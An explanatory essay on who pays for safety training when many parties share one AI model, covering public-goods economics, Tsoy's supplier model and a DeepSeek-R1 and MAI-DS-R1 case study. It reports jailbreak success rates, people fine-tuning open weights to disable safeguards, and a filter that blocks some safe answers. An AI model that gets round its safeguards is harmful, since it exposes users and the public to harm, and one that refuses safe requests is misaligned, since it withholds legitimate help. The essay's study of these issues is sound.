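# Who pays for safety training when several parties share one AI model

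## Why safety work on a shared model is hard to fund

A large AI model is expensive to train but cheap to copy, so one model is often used in many products. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review of the evidence on AI risks, puts the cost of developing a leading model at hundreds of millions of dollars and notes that a small number of models now underpin applications in healthcare, finance and education. A fault in one of these models can spread to every application that depends on it. Fixing the fault helps those applications even if their owners paid nothing for the work, which makes the work hard to fund.

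In a simple example, five parties share one language model. A developer trains the model and publishes its weights, the numerical parameters that determine how it behaves. This makes it an open-weight model, which anyone can download, run and modify. A host runs the model on its own servers and sells access. A bank buys access from the host for its customer chat, and a school does the same for a homework tutor. A hospital instead downloads a copy and runs it on its own machines, so that patient records never leave the building. The developer is upstream, and the other four parties are downstream.

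Real chains are often longer because people adapt open models and publish the results. Alibaba's Qwen family has become the usual starting point, according to *The ATOM Report* (2026), a survey of open language models. Although Meta and Google released few models over the preceding year, Meta's Llama and Google's Gemma each still account for about a tenth of the adapted models uploaded to Hugging Face, the main public repository.

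### What the money buys

Safety training is further training that makes a model refuse harmful requests and behave reliably. Many of its training examples come from red-teaming, in which people or programs look for ways to make the model misbehave and record the prompts and responses. Safety evaluation measures how often or how badly the model misbehaves. Filters are separate programs that screen the model's inputs and outputs.

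Human labour is the expensive part. *Human or Synthetic?* (2026), which compares human-made and machine-made training data, bases its human cost on Ganguli and colleagues, who spent at least $60,000 on crowdworkers to collect data they described in 2022. Machine-made examples cost between one and two cents each, but those examples taught helpfulness and summarising, not refusal, so their cost is only a rough guide to the price of safety data. Running a finished test is also cheap. *Addressing Benchmarking Gaps in Large Language Models for Health and Medicine* (2025) gives a cost of about $5 for a set of 81 privacy traps and $10 for a 415-item bias test. These figures cover the fees for running the models but not the time spent designing the questions.

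Most of the cost of safety training comes before the model is first used and does not grow with the number of users. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) says that this cost pattern in AI safety research, together with the research's benefits to outsiders, is the standard argument for public grants. Filters, by contrast, need extra computing power for every request, so their cost rises with traffic.

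It also matters whether safety measures are in the model's weights or on the host's servers. Safety training changes the weights, so its effects are in every copy, and the hospital gets them along with the bank and the school. The host's filters stay on its servers, so the hospital doesn't get them. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), which documents two open-weight models, states that the models follow OpenAI's safety policies by default, but that some developers "will need to implement extra safeguards" to match the protections on OpenAI's own services. A developer can publish a filter with the weights, but users can trivially switch it off, as *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) points out. Safety training is harder to remove, though enough further training on enough data will undo it. The developer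 also can't recall copies it has already released or make the hospital install a safer version.

Hosts also have reason to economise on filters, because they probably have little room to charge for them. Most hosts list popular open-weight models within 5% of the official price, though speed varies widely, according to *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* (2026). The study did not measure filtering.

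### Public goods, club goods and free riders

Economists call a good rival if one person's use leaves less for others, and excludable if its owner can keep non-payers out. A public good is neither rival nor excludable, while a club good is excludable but not rival. *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues, 2025) gives a stable climate as an example of a public good and a satellite network as an example of a club good.

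Safety training in published weights is a public good by this definition, because the hospital's download takes nothing from the bank and the developer cannot stop anyone who hasn't paid from downloading. If the developer had kept the weights private and sold access, the same training would be a club good. The host's filters are also a club good. Red-teaming data is a public good if its owner publishes it and a club good if a few firms share it only among themselves.

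Suppose a safety-training job on the open-weight model costs 100 and is worth 40 to each of the five parties, including the developer, which sells products built on the model. Together they would gain 200, or 100 more than the cost. But the bank or any other party paying alone would spend 100 to gain 40, so if each decides separately, nobody pays and the training does not happen. Economists call this underprovision, which means spending less on a shared good than would be best for its users as a group.

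If the five parties split the bill equally, each pays 20 and comes out 20 ahead. However, the hospital may notice that if it drops out, the work will still go ahead, because the other four will pay 25 each for something worth 40 to each of them. The hospital could then free-ride, getting its 40 of benefit for nothing. The school can reason the same way, leaving three parties to pay 33 each. Those three might keep paying, since each knows that if it left, the remaining two would have to pay 50 each for something worth 40, and the deal would fail. But nothing determines which three parties pay, and each would rather be one of the two that don't.

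If the model were closed, the developer could exclude customers who don't pay. It could charge each of the other four 30 for access to the safer version, collect 120 and cover its costs, and each customer would still be 10 ahead. How much it could actually collect depends on bargaining, which can be analyzed with formal models of investment. A developer that has given the weights away can't charge this fee.

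Underprovision is hard to observe directly because nobody knows the ideal amount of safety work. Casper and colleagues provide some indirect evidence. They read the documentation of ten widely downloaded open-weight model families from 2025, one per organisation. Six described some selection of training data for safety. Only one, OpenAI's gpt-oss, reported tests of the model's behaviour after deliberate tampering, and none mentioned training to resist tampering. Companies may have done work they did not report, and immature methods may explain part of the gap. But Casper and colleagues also judge that private firms' incentives to develop robust safeguards of this kind are "currently limited", which fits the five-party example.

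### Varian's three cases

The example treats safety as a single job that someone either buys or does not. Usually the parties choose how much to do, and their efforts combine in different ways. Varian (2004) modelled this for computer systems in *System Reliability and Free Riding*. Each party *i* chooses an effort *x*ᵢ, at a cost of *c*ᵢ per unit, and receives a value *v*ᵢ if the system works. The probability *P* that the system works rises with effort, but each extra unit adds less. *P* may depend on the sum of the efforts, on the smallest or on the largest. Varian illustrates these cases with a city wall, whose strength may depend on everyone's labour added together or on its lowest point. In the third case there are several walls, and only the highest counts.

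When safety depends on the parties' total effort, each party wants work to continue until its benefit from one more unit equals its cost of providing that unit, that is, until *P*′ = *c*ᵢ/*v*ᵢ. The party with the highest ratio of benefit to cost wants the most work done. Once it has done that much, nobody else has a reason to add anything, so it does all the work and the rest ride free. It also stops too early for the group, because it counts only its own benefit. For the group, work should continue until *P*′ equals the lowest unit cost divided by the sum of everyone's benefits.

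Suppose that *x* units of safety effort make a model safe with probability *P*(*x*) = 1 − 1/(1 + *x*), that each unit costs 1, and that a safe model is worth 4 to each party using it. If each party considers only its own benefit, the parties buy 1 unit in total, however many of them there are, and the model is safe with probability 0.5. But the best amount for the group grows with the number of users. With five users it is about 3.5 units, which would raise the probability to 0.78.

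Red-teaming comes closest to this case. Kennedy, Patlak and colleagues (2025), in *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You*, describe its main aim as covering a model's whole "harm surface". Testers with different backgrounds find different failures, and they argue that a developer's in-house team cannot achieve this coverage alone. One public exercise they review, run with the US National Institute of Standards and Technology in 2024, enrolled 457 people to attack three models, for instance by getting a meal planner to give harmful advice about food. Red-teaming fits Varian's sum only loosely, since two testers who find the same fault contribute no more than one would. But there is still free-riding, as Kennedy and colleagues observe that firms building applications may be unable or unwilling to run such tests, and trust instead that the underlying model is safe enough.

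Varian shows that when one party moves first and the others can see what it did, total effort is either the same as when everyone moves at once or lower. The first mover can do nothing and leave the job to someone who will then find it worth doing. In a model supply chain, the developer moves first. If it expects the bank to pay for safety training, it may release the model without any, even if it cares somewhat more about the result than the bank does.

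In the weakest-link case, effort above the minimum is wasted, so each party matches the least careful one. A shared model fits this case when failures in its least careful deployment hurt everyone. Suppose the school has no technical staff and removes the host's filters because they block biology homework. If a scandal follows and the public blames the model by name, the bank's careful filtering will not protect the bank. When all parties have the same costs and benefits, free-riding does no damage here. Many outcomes are possible, but the best of them is also the best for the group, since a party that slacks lowers its own result too. With unequal costs, the party for whom care is most expensive sets the level of care, and reliability tends to fall as more parties join. Money then does the most good at the weakest point, so the bank would do better to pay for the school's filters than to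 double its own.

This reasoning does not apply to a fraudster who downloads the weights, because it assumes that everyone wants the system to work. Casper and colleagues report that people have already fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models specifically to disable their safeguards. The weakest copy therefore has no protection against deliberate misuse, and the bank and the hospital cannot change that by being more careful. Work on the weights before release can still help. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, removing harmful material from the training data can be ten times as effective against malicious retraining as defences that developers add afterwards, though the model may lose some useful abilities.

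A shared test is an example of the best-shot case. If all five parties write a test for dangerous medical advice, only the best one is needed, and the money spent on the other four is wasted. One party should write the test, ideally the one that can do so for the least money. The incentives are the same as with total effort: the party with the highest ratio of benefit to cost writes the test, the others use it, and it is less thorough than the group would want. That party may not be the one that can write it for the least money. The hospital, with doctors on its staff, could write the test for less than the developer, but if the developer has far more at stake, it will write the test itself at a higher cost.

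Varian also asks which penalties would correct these outcomes. When safety depends on total effort, the party that can prevent failure at the lowest cost should face a fine equal to everyone else's losses, so that it weighs those losses as its own. This does not work in general when safety depends on the weakest link, where everyone has to make an effort. In that case, a court or regulator has to set a standard of care and penalize anyone who falls below it.

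### Safety as a global public good

Blomquist and colleagues extend the argument from a few firms to the whole world. They write that safety research spreads across borders through open papers and open code, so a company bears the full cost of work whose benefits it cannot capture, and countries can free-ride on one another just as companies do. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) applies similar reasoning to open-weight models. It calls managing their risks an "area of mutual interest" because these models cross borders and no single developer can control them.

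Blomquist and colleagues raise several serious objections to their own framing of AI safety as a public good. The few developers best placed to act may feel less responsible if the duty belongs to everyone. Companies may invest less in research if they have to give away the results. Some safety research also makes models more capable, which gives states a reason to keep it secret, and patents and trade secrets can prevent others from using safety tools. The "public good" label fits published knowledge and the training inside published weights well, but it fits a proprietary filter badly. "AI safety" as a whole includes both kinds.

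The argument also applies less to a firm whose customers punish accidents, because that firm has a private reason to pay for safety. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) gives the example of competing travel agencies whose chatbots might offer unqualified legal advice about cancelled bookings. An agency that damages its reputation this way loses business, so it will pay for safer behaviour, either by training the model on its own data or by paying the provider to do it. The bank in the running example has the same incentive.

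The 40 that each party gains from the training job already includes its private reason to pay, and it falls short of the job's cost of 100. If one firm would lose more than 100 from an accident, that firm will fund the job alone and the others will benefit without paying. In practice, a party's gain may also be less than 40. *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (2025), a study of AI supply chains, describes how a downstream firm can blame the model while the upstream provider blames the way the firm built it into its product, so that neither bears the full cost of the failure. Some harms to outsiders are also left out of the 40. If someone uses the model to make fake intimate images of a stranger who is not a customer of any firm sharing the model, those firms lose little by having left the safeguard unfunded.

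## One supplier and many competing firms: a 2026 economic model

In the five-party example, a developer that kept its weights private could charge its customers for safety training, but how much it could collect depended on bargaining. Tsoy models that bargaining and its effect on what each side spends. One developer, the supplier, sells access to a language model to several firms that compete for the same consumers, like the travel agencies with their chatbots. When the model misbehaves, the firms lose money through fines or damage to their reputation. The supplier loses nothing directly, so it has a reason to pay for safety only because firms will pay more for a safer model.

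The game has four stages. The supplier chooses how much safety training to do, and then negotiates an access fee with each firm separately. Each firm then decides how much safety training of its own to add. Finally, the firms compete in the market by choosing how much to produce. At every stage the parties know what has happened so far and can work out what will follow, so Tsoy solves the game from the last stage backwards.

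### Costs and safety data

Tsoy measures safety training by the amount of data that a party collects for it. With the model in use, a firm's cost of making one unit of its product is

*c* = *a* + *b* / (*n*_eff)^β

where *n*_eff is the effective amount of safety data behind the firm's version of the model. The constant *a* is the cost that would remain if the model were perfectly trained. It includes any accidents that more data cannot prevent. The constant *b* is the extra cost of avoidable accidents when the model has only its baseline safety, and β sets how quickly that cost falls as data accumulate. If β is 1, doubling the effective data halves the cost of avoidable accidents.

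The effective data come from the firm and the supplier together:

*n*_eff = *k* + *n*^ρ

Here *k* is the data the firm collects itself and *n* is the supplier's data, counted so that *n* = 1 stands for the model's safety before any extra work. The exponent ρ, between 0 and 1, describes how well the supplier's general data carry over to the firm's task. If ρ is 1/2, 25 units of the supplier's data do as much for a travel agency as 5 units of the agency's own. Unlike the agency's data, which help only the agency, the supplier's data help every firm. Each firm pays λ per unit of data, and the supplier pays λₚ for each unit beyond *n* = 1.

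Experiments support this formula's diminishing returns better than its smooth curve. *PolicyAlign* (2026), which trains models to follow written safety policies, reports a larger improvement when training examples increased from 500 to 1,000 than from 1,000 to 2,000. In *SafeMERGE* (2025), however, more data sometimes came with worse results. On one test, a Qwen-2 model's harmfulness score fell from 15.5 with 100 safety examples to 6.8 with 500, then rose to 9.2 with 2,500.

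### The firms' target

A firm keeps adding data until the next unit saves no more than it costs. Let *A* be the amount by which the firm's profit rises for each unit fall in its production cost. The firm then chooses *k* to make

−*Ab* / (*k* + *n*^ρ)^β − λ*k*

as large as possible. The gain from one more unit of data equals its price when β*Ab* / (*k* + *n*^ρ)^(β+1) = λ. Solving for the effective data gives a target, which Tsoy writes as

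*k*ₘ = (β*bA*/λ)^(1/(1+β))

Each firm adds to what the supplier has provided until the total reaches a target, *k*ₘ, and adds nothing if the supplier has already passed it. While the firms are still adding, extra work by the supplier saves them money but does not make the final product any safer. The target is higher when accidents cost the firms more or the market is larger, and lower when data are expensive.

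Competition makes the firms spend more than would maximize the industry's combined profit. A firm with fewer accidents has lower costs, so it produces more and takes sales from its rivals. The rivals' losses partly cancel that firm's gain for the industry, but the firm counts only its own gain. The size of the effect depends on how similar the firms' products are, which Tsoy measures with γ, from 0 for unrelated products to 1 for identical ones. With ten firms and γ = 1/2, a cost reduction is four times as valuable to the firm that achieves it as to the industry under Tsoy's formulas. If β is 1 and the firms' target is 8, the target that maximizes industry profit is 4.

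Cheaper production also benefits consumers. If their gains are counted, the best target in this example is about 7.7, close to what the firms choose, so the firms are not necessarily spending too much from society's point of view. Adding competitors does not always raise the target. When there are more firms, each sells less and has less to gain from reducing its costs, so *k*ₘ falls as their number grows.

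### Why the supplier stops early

The supplier and a firm negotiate a fee that divides the firm's gain from having the model. The supplier's share is φ, its bargaining power. By then the supplier has already paid for safety training and cannot get the money back, so the cost of training does not affect the fee. The supplier therefore bears all of the cost but receives a fraction φ of the value it created.

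Suppose ten firms each pay a subscription, a fixed fee on top of the cost of running the model. Let a unit of data cost 1 for everyone, with ρ = 1/2, φ = 1/2 and *k*ₘ = 8. One more unit of supplier data saves each firm 1/(2√*n*) units of its own, or 5/√*n* in total. The supplier collects half of this saving in higher fees, so it stops adding data when 2.5/√*n* equals the cost of a unit, at *n* = 6.25. The total bill would be lowest at *n* = 25, where the whole saving equals the cost of a unit.

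| Supplier's data | Effective data from supplier | Data each firm adds | Supplier's bill | Firms' combined bill | Total bill |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (baseline only) | 1 | 7 | 0 | 70 | 70 |
| 6.25 (supplier's choice) | 2.5 | 5.5 | 5.25 | 55 | 60.25 |
| 25 (lowest total) | 5 | 3 | 24 | 30 | 54 |

Final safety is 8 in every row. Only the bill changes, because ten firms separately pay for work that the supplier could do once.

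Raising training from 6.25 to 25 would cost the supplier another 18.75 and bring in only 12.5 more in fees, so it would lose 6.25. The firms would save 25 on data, pay the extra 12.5 in fees and end up 12.5 better off. If they offered the supplier an additional 8, for example, everyone would gain. But each firm negotiates only for itself, and a firm that made such an offer alone would pay for training that helps its nine rivals just as much. Tsoy calls this a collective-action problem. The supplier therefore provides too little training, even though that training is a club good.

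If the firms pay by the token (the unit of text that a model processes) instead of by subscription, each use costs them more, so they use the model less and the supplier earns less from safety. With ten firms and γ = 1/2, the supplier's choice falls from 6.25 to about 4.1. A rival supplier would not change the investment. In a sketch of that case, Tsoy finds that being able to switch gives each firm a better fallback in negotiations, which lowers its fee. But the supplier still collects the same fraction of every *additional* saving, so it has the same reason to train.

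### When the firms add nothing

The supplier's training is worth more when more firms use it. Suppose there are now forty firms, in a market large enough to keep their target at 8, and let β be 1. The supplier will buy about 74 units of data, which gives every firm an effective level of 8.6. This is above the firms' target, so they add nothing of their own and pay for safety only through their fees.

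In this case the supplier's low return makes the model less safe. If the supplier received all of the firms' gain instead of half, it would buy about 118 units and raise the effective level to 10.9, which would cut the cost of avoidable accidents by about a fifth. With ten firms, the same bargaining problem only made safety more expensive.

Whether 8.6 is too low depends on the goal. A firm will pay more for a safer model partly because it can take business from its rivals, but that doesn't raise the industry's total profit. With forty firms and equal bargaining power, if the goal is industry profit, the supplier does too little safety training only when the firms' products hardly compete (γ below 0.05). If the goal also includes consumers' gains from lower prices, the supplier does too little at any value of γ.

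### Free weights

A developer that publishes its weights has almost no bargaining power, because firms can use the model without a deal. Setting φ to 0 roughly models this case. The supplier then collects none of the value of its safety work and stays at the baseline, *n* = 1. This use of φ is an inference from the formulas, since Tsoy leaves a full treatment of open-weight models to future work. It agrees with a short sketch in Tsoy's appendix, in which firms that use an open-weight model get no extra training from the supplier and reach *k*ₘ on their own.

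With ten firms, each now buys 7 units of data and the total bill rises to 70, but safety stays at 8. With forty firms, safety falls from 8.6 to 8 and the bill rises from about 73 to 280. In both cases the main loss is duplicated work. One could look for this among the later users of DeepSeek's R1 model. These results assume that every firm has a safety target of 8. A firm that loses little from accidents may have a target below 1 and will use the free model as it is.

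Real developers of open-weight models do benefit from releasing them. Qiu, Laufer and colleagues (2025), in *A Formal Model of the Economic Impacts of AI Openness Regulation*, assume that a developer gives up usage fees when it opens a model but gains in reputation as the adapted model improves. Some developers also sell services around free weights. Alibaba, for example, publishes its Qwen models and charges firms for hosting and running them (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2025, *The Economics of AI Foundation Models*). If safer models bring in more hosting customers, Alibaba has a reason to go beyond the baseline. Zero is therefore the lowest plausible value of φ for open weights, and a particular developer's value may be higher.

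### Subsidies

In Tsoy's model, the effect of a subsidy that makes safety data cheaper depends on who receives it. While the firms are still adding their own safety data, a subsidy to them raises their target and makes the product safer. A subsidy to the supplier in that case reduces duplication but leaves final safety unchanged. Once the firms have stopped adding data, only a subsidy to the supplier increases safety.

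Suppose a government pays half of the supplier's data costs in the ten-firm example. The supplier then bears half the cost and collects half the saving, so it chooses 25, the amount with the lowest total cost. The subsidy costs 12, and the firms gain 12.5. The government could recover the 12 by taxing the firms, and they would still be slightly better off. Tsoy suggests covering part of the subsidy with taxes on the participants.

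If the government instead pays half of the firms' data costs, their target rises from 8 to about 11.3 (with β = 1), but the supplier cuts its own data from 6.25 to about 1.6. Collecting data now costs the firms less, so they will pay less to avoid it. The government gets a safer product for about 50, but the ten firms duplicate even more work.

Both of these subsidies pay for safety work. In a separate economic model, Xu and colleagues find that when a subsidy instead pays for *using* an AI model, the developer may raise its fee by more than the subsidy and disclose less about the model. The firm that was supposed to benefit then pays more per use and does less to adapt the model to its customers' needs.

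In Tsoy's model, minimum safety requirements never reduce total investment, though very strict ones may drive the supplier or the firms away.

### Where the assumptions matter

Tsoy's formulas treat all the firms as identical. If the firms differ, each has its own target, and the supplier's choice has a simple form only if its training is below every target or above all of them. For example, if accidents cost the school a quarter of what they cost the bank, and the two are otherwise alike, the school's target is half the bank's (with β = 1). The supplier's training may then replace part of the bank's own safety training, while the school adds none to its version.

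Also unlike Tsoy's firms, the bank, the school and the hospital don't compete with one another. This removes the extra spending that comes from taking rivals' customers, but the duplication remains. In the ten-firm example with subscription fees, the supplier chooses 6.25 regardless of how similar the firms' products are.

Another assumption is that the supplier's work survives any changes the firms make to the model. Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, trained four small Llama and Qwen models on harmless tasks, such as school mathematics problems, and tested them on 1,840 unsafe prompts. Safety usually got worse early in training and recovered later. By the end, the smallest Llama model was more harmful on average than at the start, the two largest models were about the same, and one Qwen model had improved.

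These measurements are rough because models that had learned to answer multiple-choice questions with a single letter sometimes answered harmful requests the same way, and the automated judge marked many of those letters as unsafe. Still, the results don't support the assumption that the supplier's contribution always stays intact. If a firm expects its own adaptation to undo some of the supplier's safety training, it will pay less for that training, and the supplier will do less of it.

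In Tsoy's version with token fees, a regulator moves part of the firms' existing liability to the supplier, which otherwise bears none. Investment and profits do not change, because the supplier raises its fees to cover the new cost. Adding liability on top of what the firms already bear increases safety spending if training can prevent most of the accidents. If training can prevent few of them, the added cost mainly shrinks the market, and safety spending can fall.

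The model's main measure of welfare adds up profits and consumers' gains from buying the product, but leaves out direct harm to consumers from accidents. Tsoy adds this harm in an appendix and finds two opposing effects. Safety training prevents some accidents, which is a reason to do more of it. But it also makes production cheaper, so firms sell more, and each additional sale carries some risk that training cannot remove. The first effect is larger when training can prevent most of the harm. In the ten-firm example with γ = 1/2 and β = 1, suppose that training could eventually prevent all of it, and that avoidable accidents cost consumers as much as they cost the firms. The best target for society then rises from about 7.7 to 10.6, so the firms' own choice of 8 goes from slightly too high to clearly too low. Harm to outsiders, such as victims of fake intimate images, would raise the best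 target further.

Tsoy also excludes catastrophic risks. The model covers smaller errors that become steadily rarer with more data, and the party that causes an accident pays for it. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) shows that competition can have the opposite effect when the risk is catastrophic. In its model, developers race to build artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most cognitive work at least as well as people), and each divides limited resources between speed and safety. When more developers enter, each puts a larger share into speed, and the danger grows. Developers may even continue when they expect success to do more harm than good. In the University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*, Dziuda explains that a catastrophe would affect them whether they took part or not, so they may as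 well try to win.

The two models give different results about competition because spending on safety has different consequences in each. In Tsoy's model, a firm that spends more on safety gains customers and loses no time. In the race model, safety takes resources away from speed, and the first to finish wins an enormous prize. The firms in Tsoy's model adapt an existing product, so the race model applies more naturally to their supplier. But downstream firms can also lose by being late. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that a company that delays a release for more testing risks losing market share to less cautious rivals.

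In *AI Safety and Competition*, Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026) find that competition can lead firms to deploy too early or too late. Firms may rush to get ahead of their rivals, or they may wait and free-ride on what rivals learn by deploying first. Rushing is more likely when the firms' technologies are more closely correlated, which is worrying for firms that all build on the same model. Tsoy's model has no delays, so it cannot capture either problem.

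### When an adapter free-rides

*Fine-Tuning Games* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2023) describes a supplier and an adapter who agree on how to divide a product's revenue before either does any work. The supplier then builds a general AI model, and the adapter decides whether to improve it for a particular use. The paper is about performance, not safety, but it gives an exact condition for when the adapter contributes nothing.

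Let *s* be the supplier's share of the revenue, so that the adapter keeps 1 − *s*. Two comparisons mostly settle what the adapter does. The first is whether its share of the revenue from selling the model unchanged exceeds its costs of doing so. The second is whether its share of the *added* revenue from a first small improvement exceeds the cost of that improvement. If both answers are yes, the adapter contributes. If both are no, it stays out of the market. An adapter free-rides when selling the model as it is pays but improving it does not. (If only the improvement pays, the adapter contributes when enough work would make the product profitable, and otherwise stays out.)

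Laufer and colleagues illustrate the game with a supplier that takes 80% of the revenue and builds a model with a performance of 21, where each unit of performance earns 1. An adapter that sells this model unchanged receives 4.2. Adding one more unit would earn the adapter only 0.2, so if that unit costs 0.3, it leaves performance at 21, although the two parties together would gain 0.7 from the improvement. Such an adapter is a free-rider only in a limited sense, because it adds no work but still gives the supplier most of the revenue.

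The firms in Tsoy's model agree on a fee before choosing how much data to collect, so each keeps the whole benefit of its own work. They add nothing only because the supplier has already done enough. In *Fine-Tuning Games*, by contrast, an adapter may stop because too much of the benefit goes to someone else. Giving the supplier a larger share encourages it to do more but discourages the adapter. Laufer and colleagues find that even a supplier that could dictate the terms would sometimes leave the adapter part of the revenue. In one version of their model, if the adapter can make improvements at half the supplier's cost, the supplier does best by keeping only two-thirds of the revenue.

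Applying this condition to safety also requires assuming that a safer product earns more. A buyer can often see whether a homework tutor gives good explanations, but not how it would respond to a student in crisis. If buyers cannot see an improvement in safety and accidents cost the adapter nothing, the first unit of safety work brings in no revenue, so the adapter will not do it even if the supplier lets it keep every dollar of sales.

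## DeepSeek-R1: safety training paid for by later users

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, an open-weight language model that writes out its reasoning before it answers. Within months Microsoft and several research groups had each paid to give copies of it more safety training. This looks like the duplicated spending in Tsoy's model, where a supplier that earns nothing from safer weights leaves the work to later users. The match is only partial because DeepSeek did pay for some safety training, though it kept its strongest protection for its own service.

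### What DeepSeek paid for

*DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) is the company's own account of the training. DeepSeek compiled 106,000 prompts with answers labelled safe or unsafe, and used them to train a separate model that scores answers for safety. It then trained R1 on 12,000 questions designed to draw out harmful answers, rewarding the answers that scored well. In the same stage, it trained R1 on another 66,000 questions, rewarding helpful answers.

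The computing for the safety training was cheap. DeepSeek puts the cost of turning its base model into R1 at $294,000 in rented chip time, including $82,000 to train the final model. It doesn't give a figure for safety, but safety questions were about 15% of the general questions, which DeepSeek used only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in the second of two training rounds. If every step cost the same, safety took at most roughly $3,000 of the $82,000. Writing and labelling the examples probably cost more than that, and the $294,000 excludes wages.

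DeepSeek also published six smaller models, which it made by training existing Qwen and Llama models on 800,000 examples, mostly of R1's reasoning. It did not put these models through the stage in which it trained R1 with safety rewards. DeepSeek wanted to show what training on the examples could achieve alone, and left that stage "to the broader research community". Much of the later safety work by academics was on these smaller models.

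### The filter stays on DeepSeek's servers

People who use R1 through DeepSeek's own service also get a filter. After each exchange, a program checks the user's message against a list of sensitive keywords. If it finds one, it sends the conversation to V3, an earlier DeepSeek model, with eleven written standards. The service may then retract the answer, depending on V3's assessment. The keyword check saves money because only flagged conversations need a second model.

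DeepSeek tested R1 with and without this filter. Its main test has 1,120 questions in Chinese and English, covering 28 kinds of harm. DeepSeek also combined these questions with 2,232 jailbreak templates, wordings meant to get around a model's safeguards. It also ran HarmBench, a public test consisting of harmful requests, and a version of its own test in 50 languages.

| DeepSeek's test of R1 | Without the filter | With the filter |
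|---|---|---|
| Unsafe answers to direct questions | 25.2% | 8.5% |
| Refusals of direct questions | 5.6% | 27.3% |
| Unsafe answers to jailbreak prompts | 85.9% | 4.3% |
| Refusals of jailbreak prompts | 1.9% | 87.3% |
| HarmBench safety score (higher is safer) | 35.0 | 89.3 |
| Safety score across 50 languages (higher is safer) | 74.2 | 85.9 |

Anyone who downloads R1 gets the model in the left-hand column. If the hospital from the running example hosted R1 itself, the model would give unsafe answers to about a quarter of the direct questions and to most of the jailbreak prompts. A school using DeepSeek's service would get far fewer unsafe answers. The low HarmBench score exaggerates the gap somewhat, because R1 lost many points for reproducing song lyrics, which is a copyright problem.

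The filter also blocks some safe answers. On direct questions, it cut unsafe answers by 16.7 percentage points but raised refusals by 21.7 points, so about 5% of the questions lost a safe answer. A host that copies the filter will therefore disappoint some customers.

DeepSeek recommends that other hosts build a similar system, and *DeepSeek-R1* prints the instructions for V3 in full. The design is therefore a public good, although each host must pay to run its own copy. Some hosts may also want different rules. For example, one of DeepSeek's eleven standards requires answers to comply with local policies and laws, and a host in another country may disagree with DeepSeek about what that standard should cover.

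*DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025), an outside study of how R1 reasons, reached a similar view of the unfiltered model. It found that R1 answered a substantial share of unsafe prompts harmfully, and it found some evidence that R1 is much less safe than V3. DeepSeek's figures are consistent with this, since V3 without the filter gave unsafe answers to 17.6% of direct questions and 36.4% of jailbreak prompts. A firm that replaced V3 with R1 on its own servers therefore got better reasoning but needed more protection.

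DeepSeek's safety report uses scores the company took from a public leaderboard in April 2025, so the present version came out at least three months after the model's weights. Early adopters may therefore not have known the report's findings, and had to test the model themselves or rely on other people's tests.

### Microsoft's version

Microsoft released MAI-DS-R1, its re-trained version of R1, in April 2025. Microsoft wanted to make the model safer and to get it to answer questions on topics that R1 avoids, such as Chinese governance and some historical events. Both changes affect when the model refuses, but only the first is safety work.

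Microsoft used a different dataset for each aim, according to *MAI-DS-R1*, its documentation on the Azure cloud service. About 110,000 safety examples came from Tulu 3, a public training set from the nonprofit Allen Institute for AI (Ai2). Microsoft developed about 350,000 multilingual examples itself to cover the topics with reported biases. It then had R1 write new reasoning and answers for the questions in both sets.

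The search company Perplexity had already retrained R1 to answer questions on the avoided topics, and called the result R1-1776. Microsoft compared all three models on 3,300 prompts about those topics in 11 languages. The original R1 gave uncensored answers to 30.7% of the prompts, R1-1776 to 99.1%, and MAI-DS-R1 to 99.3%.

For safety, Microsoft used 320 requests from HarmBench and counted how often each model's answer did what the request asked.

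| Harmful requests that succeeded | R1 | R1-1776 | MAI-DS-R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 320 requests | 44.1% | 48.1% | 20.9% |
| Copyrighted text | 75.0% | 78.7% | 26.3% |
| Other harm, request refers to supplied context | 49.4% | 55.6% | 32.1% |
| Other harm, request stands alone | 25.8% | 28.9% | 12.6% |

Microsoft's training cut the number of successful requests from 141 to 67. The rates imply that 39 of the 74 successes prevented involved copyrighted text. Excluding copyright requests, the success rate fell from about 34% to 19%. It fell more for chemical and biological threats (from 35.7% to 14.3%) than for cybercrime (from 51.9% to 38.5%). The model's general knowledge and reasoning stayed about the same.

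R1-1776 shows what happened when a firm unblocked the topics without Microsoft's safety examples. In its answers, the model complied with 13 more harmful requests than R1, a difference small enough to be chance, and its written reasoning was harmful less often than R1's. Still, unblocking the topics did not make the answers safer. A firm that trains a model to refuse less often on politics has some reason to teach it at the same time what it should still refuse, which may be partly why Microsoft combined the two kinds of training.

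Microsoft published the finished weights under the MIT licence, which lets anyone use, modify or sell them, but it did not publish all the data used to train them. Microsoft's Hugging Face page for the model describes the 350,000 examples as internally developed and does not link to them. Someone who wanted to train a newer model the same way could reuse Ai2's data but would have to recreate Microsoft's.

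Like DeepSeek, Microsoft kept its filter on its own servers. On Azure, the filter screens MAI-DS-R1's inputs and outputs by default. Microsoft advises developers to add filtering and monitoring, which those who run the downloaded weights elsewhere have to arrange themselves.

| Work | Who paid | Who can use it |
|---|---|---|
| Safety training in R1 | DeepSeek | Anyone who downloads R1 |
| Filter for R1 | DeepSeek | Users of DeepSeek's service |
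| Tulu 3 safety examples | Ai2 | Anyone |
| Multilingual examples on avoided topics | Microsoft | Microsoft, and others only through the trained weights |
| Safety training in MAI-DS-R1 | Microsoft | Anyone who downloads MAI-DS-R1 |
| Filter for MAI-DS-R1 | Microsoft | Azure customers |

DeepSeek did not have to pay Microsoft for this work, nor did Microsoft have to pay Ai2 for the data. Ai2 and Microsoft each seem to have had their own reason to pay. Ai2's purpose is open research. Microsoft offers R1's successor to its own cloud customers, and a harmful answer there would reflect badly on Microsoft. DeepSeek and every other host of R1 could have switched to the safer version without having to contribute.

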